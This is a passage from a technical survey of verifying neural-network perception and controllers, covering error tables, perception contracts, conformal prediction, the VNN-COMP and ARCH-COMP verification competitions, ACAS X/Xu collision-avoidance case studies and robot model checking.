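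Suppose the plane starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. According to the tables, the controller wrongly turns right 27% of the time, usually because TaxiNet reports that the plane is pointing left. The plane is then right of the line and pointing right. In this coarse model, another right turn, which has a probability of 3.7%, would exceed the 35-degree limit. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a failure rate of about 1% over the first two decisions. PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such sequences, and it took less than a tenth of a second to do this for 30 steps.

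Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a runtime guard, which looks for patterns inside TaxiNet that tend to accompany large errors. If it finds one, the system takes another picture. About 82% of the images passed the check. When the failure rate over the first two decisions is calculated from the error rates for those images, it falls to about 0.4%.

This method works for a network of any size, but its results depend on the choice of test images. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that these images are independent samples of what the plane will see, and that conditions don't change. Their model also treats repeated pictures as independent, so if the system can take ten pictures before giving up, the calculated chance of all ten failing the check is about 3 in 100 million. But if low sun spoils one picture, it will probably spoil the next nine too.

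TaxiNet's performance depends heavily on the light. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, report that it classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Pooling equal numbers of both gives an average error rate of 27%, and a model that uses this average gives a 2% chance of three wrong estimates in a row. With the error rate for dark images, that chance is 10%. The paper therefore uses separate tables for bright and dark conditions, and derives bounds that hold whatever order the conditions occur in.

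Rare errors may also be missing from the tables. TaxiNet never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, but by the formula used earlier for failure-free miles, the true rate of this error could be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to account for sampling error by computing confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but they could not get beyond four steps within two hours. They also left out any type of error that never occurred in their data.

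### Perception contracts

It is also possible to work backwards and ask how wrong the estimates can be before the machine becomes unsafe. A perception contract gives a set of acceptable estimates for each true state. The proof then needs two things:

- **Correctness:** the machine is safe whenever every estimate is in the acceptable set.
- **Conformance:** the real camera and network only produce estimates in that set.

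In the halving example, suppose the controller has only an estimate e of the state x, so the next state is x − e/2. When x is 1, the next state stays between −1 and 1 if e is between 0 and 4, so the estimate can be up to 3 too high but only 1 too low. When x is 0, e can be between −2 and 2. A single error limit for all states would have to be the strictest one, so it would reject many harmless estimates.

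The contract also depends on what the proof requires. If |x| must never increase, the only acceptable estimate at x = 0 is exactly 0. Hsieh and colleagues studied a simulated car that used LaneNet, a lane-detection network. They required the car's tracking error never to grow, and computed the largest acceptable estimation error for each range of positions and headings. This was almost zero near the centre of the lane, so LaneNet's estimates often fell outside the contract there. They consider this less of a concern because the car is already where it should be. In several of the other ranges, more than 90% of estimates met the contract when the states were divided most finely.

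For TaxiNet, Mitra and colleagues describe a method that automatically derives acceptable sequences of estimates from a model of the plane and its controller, without using the network. In Păsăreanu and colleagues' model, for example, TaxiNet must not report that the plane is on the centre line and pointing left when it is actually pointing right, because the controller would turn it further right. TaxiNet is unlikely to meet this condition, since it reported left in 10.7% of the test images where the plane was pointing right. Watson and colleagues note that you can't judge how safe the system is from a broken contract, though you can from error rates.

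Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, built a contract from a network's measured errors and looked for lighting conditions in which the contract was strict enough to prove safety. If the proof failed, their algorithm divided the starting positions into smaller sets, removed the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and tried again. Their main example was a simulated aircraft with six state variables, landing from 2.3 kilometres away.

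They wanted at least 90% of estimates to meet the contract. To measure this rate to within ε, except with probability δ, requires

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. With ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, n is about 34,500, and they used 40,000. After 12 rounds of refinement, they proved that an aircraft whose estimates always met the contract would stay on its approach path. The algorithm had removed most of the dimmest and brightest conditions, as well as some with ordinary light but strong glare from the sun. All 30 simulated landings in the remaining conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 in the removed conditions were not.

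However, only 92.4% of the sampled estimates met the contract. The rate was 98.6% during the 30 landings, which still leaves about 14 violations per landing, so the theorem does not cover a typical landing. The evidence that occasional violations are harmless comes from the simulations, and one of the 30 aircraft left the computed reachable set. For a racing drone with twelve state variables, Li and colleagues aimed for 70% and got 72.4%. They also warn that the method assumes images in operation have the same distribution as those in the samples.

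### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for bounding the errors of any network. The developer sets aside labelled images that were not used in training and measures the network's error on each one. With 99 images, there is at least a 90% probability that the error on a new image will be no larger than the 90th smallest measured error.

This works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. For 90 of those 100 ranks, the error is no larger than the bound. For n images and an acceptable failure rate α, the bound is the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The developer doesn't need to know the network's structure or how its errors are distributed.

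The ranking argument fails if the new images differ from the old ones, for example because the developer collected the old ones in daylight and the plane taxis at night. Even if the old images are representative, the 90% is an average over all conditions. If 80% of the images are bright and the bound holds for 97.5% of those, it could hold for just 60% of the dark ones.

The guarantee also applies to one image at a time. A landing with 1,000 estimates would have about 100 errors above a 90% bound. To get 90% confidence for the whole landing by adding up the risks for each image, the developer would need 99.99% confidence per image, which requires at least 9,999 held-out images. The developer could instead record 99 whole landings and rank the largest error in each. If the developer then changes the controller, the plane may fly different paths and see different images, so the old recordings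 may no longer be representative.

Mitra and colleagues describe a study that used conformal prediction to build a barrier function for a simulated racing car with noisy laser measurements. The barrier function guaranteed safety with 75% probability. They say the same technique could work with cameras, given enough calibration data.

### Larger perception networks

Proofs that examine the perception network itself are still limited to fairly small networks. Li and colleagues describe the perception software in both of their examples as well beyond what network verifiers can handle. Error tables, contracts and conformal prediction can work with larger networks because they need only the network's outputs. Falsification also scales well. One method in Mitra and colleagues' survey found failures in driving systems whose networks had hundreds of millions of parameters, but it cannot prove that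 such a system is safe.

Newer work on contracts still checks them against measured errors rather than proving that the network meets them. For example, *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a contract in reverse while the vehicle is running. Given an estimate, its method finds which true states could have produced that estimate and chooses an action based on the riskiest of them, so the vehicle can respond cautiously when the estimate is uncertain.

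Labelled data is easy to produce in a simulator but expensive to collect on real roads and runways, and Mitra and colleagues warn that a simulator may not reflect the conditions the vehicle will face. Developers also retrain their networks as new data arrives. Each new version can make different errors, so the measurements behind the old proof may no longer apply.

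## Controlled comparisons of verification tools

Most of the running times so far come from researchers testing their own tools. Two annual competitions allow a fairer comparison, because every tool attempts the same problems on comparable hardware. VNN-COMP covers open-loop verification, and ARCH-COMP has a category for networks in closed loop.

### How VNN-COMP scores a tool

Thirteen tools entered VNN-COMP in 2026. The organisers, Ladner and colleagues, ran them on rented Amazon servers. Each team could choose one of three machines of equal cost, one with 64 virtual processors and two with fewer processors plus a graphics card. Ten tools used a graphics card.

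A query consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related queries. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries in total. A benchmark entered this track if at least half the participants voted for it.

A tool earns 10 points for proving a true property or finding a valid counterexample, and nothing for running out of time or answering "unknown". A wrong answer loses 150 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more than 93.75% likely to be right. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The maximum total is therefore 2,400, and a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080.

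| Tool | Score | Queries solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

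α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the queries. SuperSimple, which solved 46%, is a deliberately minimal tool that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote as a baseline. It first attacks the network by repeatedly adjusting the input in whichever direction brings the output closest to a violation. If that fails, it computes bounds by linear relaxation, and if those don't settle the question, it gives up. It never splits a query into cases, and it ran without a graphics card.

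SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, but only 27% as many proofs. The sophisticated tools therefore mainly add proofs. The totals depend heavily on one sentence-classification benchmark, which accounts for nearly a third of all queries and more than half of those SuperSimple solved.

### A verifier written with an AI coding agent

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. They used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and an AI system writes the code. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards, which Wehbe and Bak describe as "maybe new".

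With a third colleague, Wehbe and Bak also entered nnenum, an older tool based on star sets. Vibecheck solved more than twice as many queries as nnenum and had no incorrect results, while nnenum had 58. This comparison does not isolate the effect of having an AI write the code, because nnenum ran without a graphics card and attempted far fewer benchmarks. Vibecheck could also draw on published techniques, including the tuned slopes that α,β-CROWN introduced. Bak has helped run the competition for years, so he knew what to ask the AI agent to do.

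Even so, two people with a coding agent came within 3% of the score of a tool that a large team has developed over several years. If verifiers become this easy to write, their code will give users less reason to trust them, and the proofs that some verifiers can now output for a separate checker will matter more. Nobody has found an error in Vibecheck's results, but there may be some that went undetected.

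### What a solved query amounts to

A query counts as solved even if the tool shows that the network violates the property. The winner found counterexamples for more than a third of the queries it solved. On a benchmark of networks that recognise traffic signs, α,β-CROWN solved 36 of 45 queries, all by showing that the property was false, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

The number of parameters in a network is also a poor guide to what the tools achieved:

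| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

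The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but most of these are zero and the networks have only two inputs. Five tools solved every query on them, including SobolBox, which treats the network as a black box and mainly samples its outputs. The largest network, VGG-16, has about 150,000 inputs, but some of its queries allow only one pixel to change. In the vision transformer queries, every pixel can change, though only by 1 step out of 255. The winner failed to solve 77 of these queries, even though the transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGG-16.

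Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its units could be either on or off. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen used it to make existing queries harder. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 queries in the resulting benchmark, but a newer tool, Bright, solved 82.

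A proof's usefulness depends most on how large a change it covers. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a robot's recognition of indoor objects stays the same when its camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 queries, 93 of them with a proof. However, the movements are tiny, for example a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, or a shift of 10 micrometres forwards or backwards. Covering one centimetre of movement along a line would take about 500 such proofs.

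The collision-avoidance benchmark shows more meaningful progress, because its properties cover large regions of possible encounters between aircraft. When researchers first posed these queries, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per query. PyRAT solved each of the first 45 in one to three seconds. Better hardware accounts for part of this improvement. The networks are also very small by current standards, with 300 units each.

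#### Where the tools run out of time

Kaulen also contributed a benchmark based on the six image classifiers with certified training whose accuracies were reported earlier. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, and these alone took almost 35 days of computing time.

For the competition, he chose ten queries per network, six of which had taken more than 100 seconds or had never finished. The time limits averaged six minutes. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 queries, Vibecheck 33 and PyRAT 16.

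Faster verifiers would help less than these figures suggest. For the six networks, certified accuracy was 13 to 25 percentage points below standard accuracy. If every query that timed out had ended in a proof, the gap would still have been at least 9 points for each network. In most of the remaining cases, the verifier found a small change to the image that fools the network, so only a better network would help.

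### Wrong answers

A proof can be trusted only if the verifier is sound, and the competition has revealed errors in several tools. The count of incorrect results includes both false proofs, which are dangerous, and false counterexamples, which do little harm because they are easy to expose. The highest count, 955, belongs to Agate, an early prototype whose author, David Shriver, blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

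Of NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect results, 86 were on the sentence benchmark and eight were on SoundnessBench. The 86 made its total on the sentence benchmark negative despite 963 correct answers, so it scored zero there. If it had answered "unknown" to all 94 queries, it would have gained about 140 points and finished third instead of fourth.

Ordinary benchmarks detect false proofs unreliably, because usually nobody knows the right answers. The organisers reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. Two benchmarks address this problem:

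- **SAT ReLU** consists of the 3-SAT problems translated into networks, half of which have solutions. CORA had one incorrect result here and SuperSimple had 14.
- **SoundnessBench** hides counterexamples where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. The α,β-CROWN team designed it, and their own tool's only incorrect result in the whole competition was on this benchmark.

Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers like these as the ground truth, rather than relying on disagreements between the tools.

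Results from 2026 show how easily a false proof could go unnoticed. ACT received credit for proving all 200 queries about vision transformers, while no other tool proved more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the queries for which an attack found a counterexample, and no competing tool found a counterexample to any of the rest. A program that always answered "proven" would therefore have received the same score. ACT's proofs may be correct, but it gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, and on a benchmark of CIFAR-100 images it proved 35 queries where the winner proved 127. ACT's vision transformer result also lowered α,β-CROWN's score by 38.5 points, because the organisers scale every score against the best tool's.

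SobolBox searches for the network's most extreme outputs and returns "proven" if none of them violates the property. Its author, Sarthak Das, describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs. On a benchmark of image generators, it received credit for nine, one more than the best sound method.

#### Rounding

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. The small example network has a maximum of exactly 2, so the property f ≤ 2 holds. But if the judges accept counterexamples that fall short of a violation by up to 0.0001, the input (1, 0), where f = 2, counts as a counterexample. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP used such tolerances, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be correct under the rules.

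In 2026 the organisers tightened the rules for counterexamples. The input must lie exactly within the allowed set, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output clearly violates the property, the counterexample counts, and any tool that claimed to have proved the property loses 150 points. If the output falls short of a violation by 0.0001 or less, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but no other tool loses points.

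Opposite answers to the same query can therefore both earn points. An adaptive cruise control benchmark in the competition's smaller extended track had 50 queries. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and PyRAT for 17 counterexamples, without any penalties. These add up to 51, so at least one query must have counted as both proven and violated, probably because of the tolerance rule.

Rounding can become a much bigger problem when attackers exploit it. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard constructed images that fooled a classifier even though a complete verifier had declared it robust around them. The backdoored networks mentioned earlier came from Dániel Zombori and colleagues in 2021. A simple sum shows how such attacks work. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100 million therefore changes nothing, and then subtracting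 100 million gives 0. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 1. A unit that depends on this sum could be off in the verifier's calculation but on in the deployed network.

Neither study measured how often an ordinary network would go wrong by accident. But someone who buys a network from an untrusted supplier cannot assume that the errors are accidental. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding on ordinary processors, but they do not make the same claim for graphics cards, which the fastest tools rely on.

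### Networks in closed loop

The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on neural network controllers covers a much smaller event. The four participating tools were CORA, JuliaReach, CROWN-Reach and immrax. CROWN-Reach combines the bounds from α,β-CROWN with the Taylor models of Flow\*, and immrax uses interval analysis. They attempted 12 benchmarks, some with several controllers or starting conditions. The organisers ran all the tools on the same machine but did not rank them or deduct points for errors.

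The systems have between two and twelve state variables. The table lists some of them, with the number of decisions the network makes during the period covered.

| Problem | State variables | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | proven, 3 s | proven, 3 s | proven, 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | proven, 412 s | proven, 135 s | no proof |
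| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | proven, 2 s | proven, 22 s | proven, 8 s |
| Double pendulum, one controller | 4 | 20 | undecided | proven, 67 s | proven, 825 s |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 20 | violated, 7 s | violated, 6 s | violated, 2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | proven, 33 s | proven, 3,466 s | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | undecided | no result | undecided |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 500 | proven for a smaller starting set, 227 s | no proof | no result |

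The aeroplane was easy despite its twelve variables because its controller is unsafe, and a single unsafe run is enough to show that. The quadrotor is the only system of that size for which any tool has a proof. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour and had to divide the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set a hundred times narrower in each of six variables, which is a trillionth of the original volume.

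Wang and colleagues found signs of unsoundness in CORA on a quadrotor very similar to ARCH-COMP's, so CORA's apparently far better time of 33 seconds may not come from a sound analysis. ARCH-COMP has no equivalent of SoundnessBench that would show whether CORA's developers have fixed the problem.

The navigation robot's two controllers have the same structure, but CORA verified the robustly trained one about 180 times faster. Developers who can still retrain a network may therefore gain more from robust training than from waiting for a better verifier.

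Nobody has solved the docking problem. A spacecraft starts roughly 100 to 150 metres from another and must keep below a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. The organisers attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. The margin is also very thin, since at the nearest starting position the limit is about 0.403 metres per second and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396. Even a slight over-approximation therefore exceeds the limit. JuliaReach proved the property in seven seconds when its developers halved the range of starting speeds.

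The balanced pole is hard to verify because its controller makes 50 decisions a second for ten seconds, and each one adds a little error to the computed set. CORA succeeded after its developers reduced the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the volume of the original set of starting states.

One disagreement between the tools came from how they modelled the controller's timing. For a single pendulum, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the controller brings the angle into the required range within half a second, but immrax found a run that fails. The other three model the network as updating its command every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies, whereas immrax can only represent a controller that reacts continuously. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* describes the same discrepancy. A valid proof based on the wrong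 timing assumption may not apply to the real system.

Progress in this category has been slow lately. The category has run eight times, and its 12 benchmarks have stayed the same since at least 2024. The organisers say that the set of verified, violated and undecided problems hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. The main improvement was that JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. NNV dropped out, leaving four tools, and Verisig and ReachNN, which took part in earlier years, were also absent.

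VNN-COMP includes networks with millions of parameters and thousands of inputs, while no controller in the ARCH-COMP category has more than a thousand units, five hidden layers or twelve inputs. A closed-loop tool has to analyse the network again at every decision, and its errors build up. Dividing the starting set into smaller pieces reduces these errors, but halving the range of each of twelve variables produces 4,096 pieces.

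### Who sets the questions

People who entered a tool in VNN-COMP 2026 proposed 13 of its 24 regular benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven, one of them with outside collaborators. The scores show no advantage from this, since α,β-CROWN got the full 100 points on each of the other 17 benchmarks and lost points only on three of its own.

The choice of benchmarks may also bias results more subtly, because teams tend to propose problems that their kind of method can at least attempt. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved more than nine of the 80 queries in the drone benchmark from the α,β-CROWN team. The ARCH-COMP organisers acknowledge that their own choice of benchmarks may favour some tools.

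Tuning is a more serious concern for anyone who wants to use these tools. Teams proposed and discussed the VNN-COMP benchmarks from April to June and submitted their tools by mid-July, so they had time to choose settings for each benchmark. NNV's developers say they tailor their approach to each one. An engineer who uses a tool on a new network doesn't have its developers to tune it, and may see results closer to SuperSimple's. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future competitions include less tuning and a fixed set of benchmarks for measuring progress from year to year.

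Several benchmarks are also simplified versions of the systems that inspired them. The vision transformers have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. The object detector is YOLOv2, a well-known detection network, with a much smaller network in place of its main part. A database index that originally used a tree of networks became a single network, because verifiers could not handle the step that chooses between them.

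Few of the networks come from industry. Collins Aerospace supplied three that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last, and describes them as a realistic use case for future avionics. They help to schedule maintenance rather than steer the aircraft, and each has at most 262,000 parameters. Seven of the thirteen tools solved all 62 queries about them.

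## Case reports from aircraft, spacecraft and robots

Three verifiers can now settle the aircraft collision-avoidance queries in at most two minutes per query. The queries come from a real aviation programme, and researchers have studied its collision-avoidance system at least as much as any other system in this field. Successive teams have analysed it as a table of advice, as a set of neural networks, and as networks steering an aircraft.

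### A table that advises pilots

In the 1970s, after a series of mid-air collisions, the US Federal Aviation Administration decided to develop an onboard system to warn pilots of approaching aircraft. ACAS X, the agency's design for a successor, tells the pilot how fast to climb or descend. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

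The advice comes from a large table of scores. The designers approximated encounters as a random process, gave near collisions a large penalty and alerts a small one, and calculated the expected score of each advisory in each situation. The advisory with the best expected score can still be wrong in a particular encounter.

The table divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, too many for a hybrid-systems prover to analyse directly. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore starts with a theorem about the aircraft alone. For each advisory, the researchers derived a safe region, a set of encounters in which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near collision. They then checked whether the table gives each advisory only inside its safe region.

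Suppose an aircraft is flying level, an intruder is approaching at the same altitude, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The pilot is supposed to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches that rate, which is 25 feet per second. This takes about 3 seconds, and after t seconds the aircraft has climbed at least 25t − 39 feet, so it has gained 100 feet by 5.6 seconds. If the two aircraft are closing at 1,000 feet per second, the intruder has to start about 6,100 feet away to still be 500 feet away then. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, that starting distance rises to about 11,100 feet.

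The pilot may also climb harder than advised, so an intruder above this path doesn't count as safe. Jeannin and colleagues proved the regions correct in KeYmaera X for every response that the advisory allows. They wrote each region in two forms and proved the forms equivalent. One refers to every point on the path and is easier to prove safe, while the other is a list of inequalities that a program can evaluate quickly. Most of the effort went into simplifying arithmetic with 18 variables.

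#### Comparing the table with the theorem

The table stores scores for 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories. Checking them took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores. Jeannin and colleagues counted a disagreement when the table's advisory failed the safety condition and a different advisory would have passed.

Their first condition assumed that the pilot follows one advisory forever. They applied it to about 196 billion states in which no earlier advisory was in force, and found about 15 billion disagreements. Many of these are less serious than they sound, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later if needed. The team turned many of the disagreements into test encounters for the full system, which resolved many but not all of them by issuing later advisories.

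They therefore proved a second condition, which allows one later correction. The number of disagreements fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and how hard the pilot was assumed to respond. The higher figure is 0.14% of the table. Some of these states may be harmless too, since the conditions guarantee safety but an advisory that fails them can still be safe. However, the count leaves out at least 11 billion states in which no advisory satisfied the condition.

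Individual encounters are more informative than the totals. In one, the intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet above, closing at 200 feet per second and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. If both continue, the pilot will pass about 560 feet above the intruder. The table advises "do not climb", which causes a near collision unless a further advisory arrives in time. If the pilot obeys immediately, the aircraft levels off after gaining about 70 feet, and the intruder passes about 30 feet overhead.

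In another encounter, a correction comes too late. The intruder is 1,500 feet away, 300 feet above and descending at 3,000 feet per minute. The pilot is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the table's advisory is to keep descending. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond and can act on a second advisory two seconds after that, the strongest descent available is 2,500 feet per minute, which is too slow to stay below the intruder. An initial advisory to climb would have worked.

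The ACAS X developers had independently found the "do not climb" problem in simulations and were already fixing it. The comparison covered only the points stored in the table, although the real system interpolates between them, and it assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification.

The theorem assumes that the intruder flies straight at constant speed. This is a serious limitation because the intruder's pilot is also trying to avoid a collision. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen after the older system and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, model the encounter as a game in which the intruder can manoeuvre too. They prove that the pilot can always avoid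 a collision if the aircraft start in a safe region and the intruder's acceleration stays below a fixed limit. Some limit is unavoidable because nobody can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. This result is also weaker than a proof that the table recommends a safe manoeuvre.

### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, can order a left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong), or report "clear of conflict". Its table needed more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether certified aircraft computers could hold it. To imitate the table, researchers trained 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

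Each network covers one of five previous advisories and one of nine values of the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude. It takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds, and gives every advisory a score. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used these networks to try out their verification algorithm on ten properties. They ran only the first property on all 45 networks. Seven of the ten were as follows:

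| Situation | Required output | Networks tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | Proven for 41, timed out on 4 |
| Similar to the first | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Violated by 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | Proven for all |
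| Intruder near and approaching from the left | Strong right turn | 1 | Proven |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Violated |

The team checked each of the other three properties on a single network, and all three held. The 41 proofs of the first property took about four and a half days in total.

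The team later judged the 35 failures of the second property acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The specification was wrong for these cases. The violation in the last row was a real mismatch between the network and the table. Simulations had also revealed this mismatch, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

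All ten properties are open-loop, so even if they had all held, the aircraft could still have collided. Guy Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with Jeannin and colleagues' safe regions to check whether the networks' advice prevents collisions.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022) answered this question differently in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed conditions that favour the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every instruction immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Each encounter starts with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is inactive.

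Computing forwards would mean following an enormous number of encounters, most of which end harmlessly. Bak and Tran instead used backward reachability, which starts from the collisions and works out how the aircraft could have got there. They divided the collision states into about 1.27 million cells, according to position, speed, heading and the advisory in force. For each cell, the algorithm does the following:

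1. It reverses one second of motion under that advisory, which gives the set of states that the aircraft could have been in a second earlier.
2. It runs the networks on those states and keeps only the ones in which they would have issued that advisory.
3. It repeats both steps with the remaining states.

If nothing remains, the collisions in that cell can never happen. If the aircraft are eventually more than 60,760 feet apart, the algorithm has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

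Suppose the aircraft are 300 feet apart and have been closing at 1,000 feet per second with no turn ordered. A second earlier they were 1,300 feet apart. If the network would have ordered a turn at that point, this history is impossible and the algorithm discards it. If the network would have reported "clear of conflict", the algorithm goes back another second. If it goes back 61 seconds without discarding the history, the aircraft started 61,300 feet apart, outside the system's range.

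In step 2, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network. Each set of infinitely many states then produced only finitely many different inputs, so they could run the network on all of them. The method therefore works for a network of any size or type, as long as it has few inputs. Its results apply to the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replayed each collision on the original networks. If a collision disappeared, they used finer rounding and tried again.

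The first attempt found collisions in less than a minute, and these also occurred without rounding. In one encounter, the network orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is flying slowly and still collides. The open-loop properties had missed the problem because a network can satisfy a property by ordering a turn, but whether the turn prevents a collision depends on the aircraft's speed and on every later instruction.

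In a second encounter, the intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving away from its path, and the system turns the aircraft back into danger. In a third, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder is directly behind the aircraft, where the angle given to the network jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

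They also proved that the rounded system never has a collision when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. However, 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, which is faster than airliners cruise and much faster than most drones fly, and they found another collision at 964 feet per second. The proof doesn't carry over to the original networks, although a developer could build the rounding into the product so that the proof applies.

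#### Would simulation have found the same problems?

Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude. About 17 in every 1.5 million ended in a collision, so ordinary simulation would also have shown that the system was unsafe. However, it was much worse than backward reachability at finding the conditions that lead to collisions. In the simulated collisions, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second, but backward reachability found a collision at 882. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, only about one simulation in 20 million ended in a collision.

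The simulated collisions mostly involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, with average speeds of about 133 and 998 feet per second. The slow aircraft can fly about 8,000 feet in the minute before the intruder arrives, so the collisions seem avoidable.

These networks were an early prototype, so the results don't show that any aircraft in service is unsafe. The collisions alone are also not enough to tell whether the fault is in the original table or in the networks' approximation of it.

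### Which action a robot chooses

ACAS X chooses from a short list of advisories using numerical scores. Many robots instead choose their actions with explicit rules, and researchers usually verify the rules by model checking, in which a program explores every state that a finite model can reach.

Care-O-bot is a robot assistant in a specially equipped house at the University of Hertfordshire. Sensors monitor the house, and sets of rules determine when the robot should move, speak or change its lights. Luckcuck and colleagues list a study in which researchers modelled the robot and house in Brahms, a language for modelling agents that act on their beliefs. They then translated the model into the input language of SPIN, a widely used model checker, and wrote the properties in linear temporal logic, an untimed relative of the signal temporal logic used in falsification.

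Imagine that the robot has two rules. If the fridge door is open, it goes to the living room and tells the owner. If the doorbell rings, it goes to the front door, and this rule has priority. A sensible property is

always (fridge open → eventually owner told).

SPIN looks for a run that violates the property. Because the model has finitely many states, a run in which the owner never hears about the fridge must eventually loop. Here SPIN would find a loop in which the doorbell keeps ringing and the robot never gets to the fridge rule. The designer can then change the priorities or add the assumption that the doorbell eventually stops.

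The number of states is the main limit. A model with 20 yes-or-no facts has up to about a million states, and each additional fact doubles that number. Designers therefore leave out most of the physical detail. "The robot is in the kitchen" becomes a single fact, and the proof doesn't cover whether the robot can get there.

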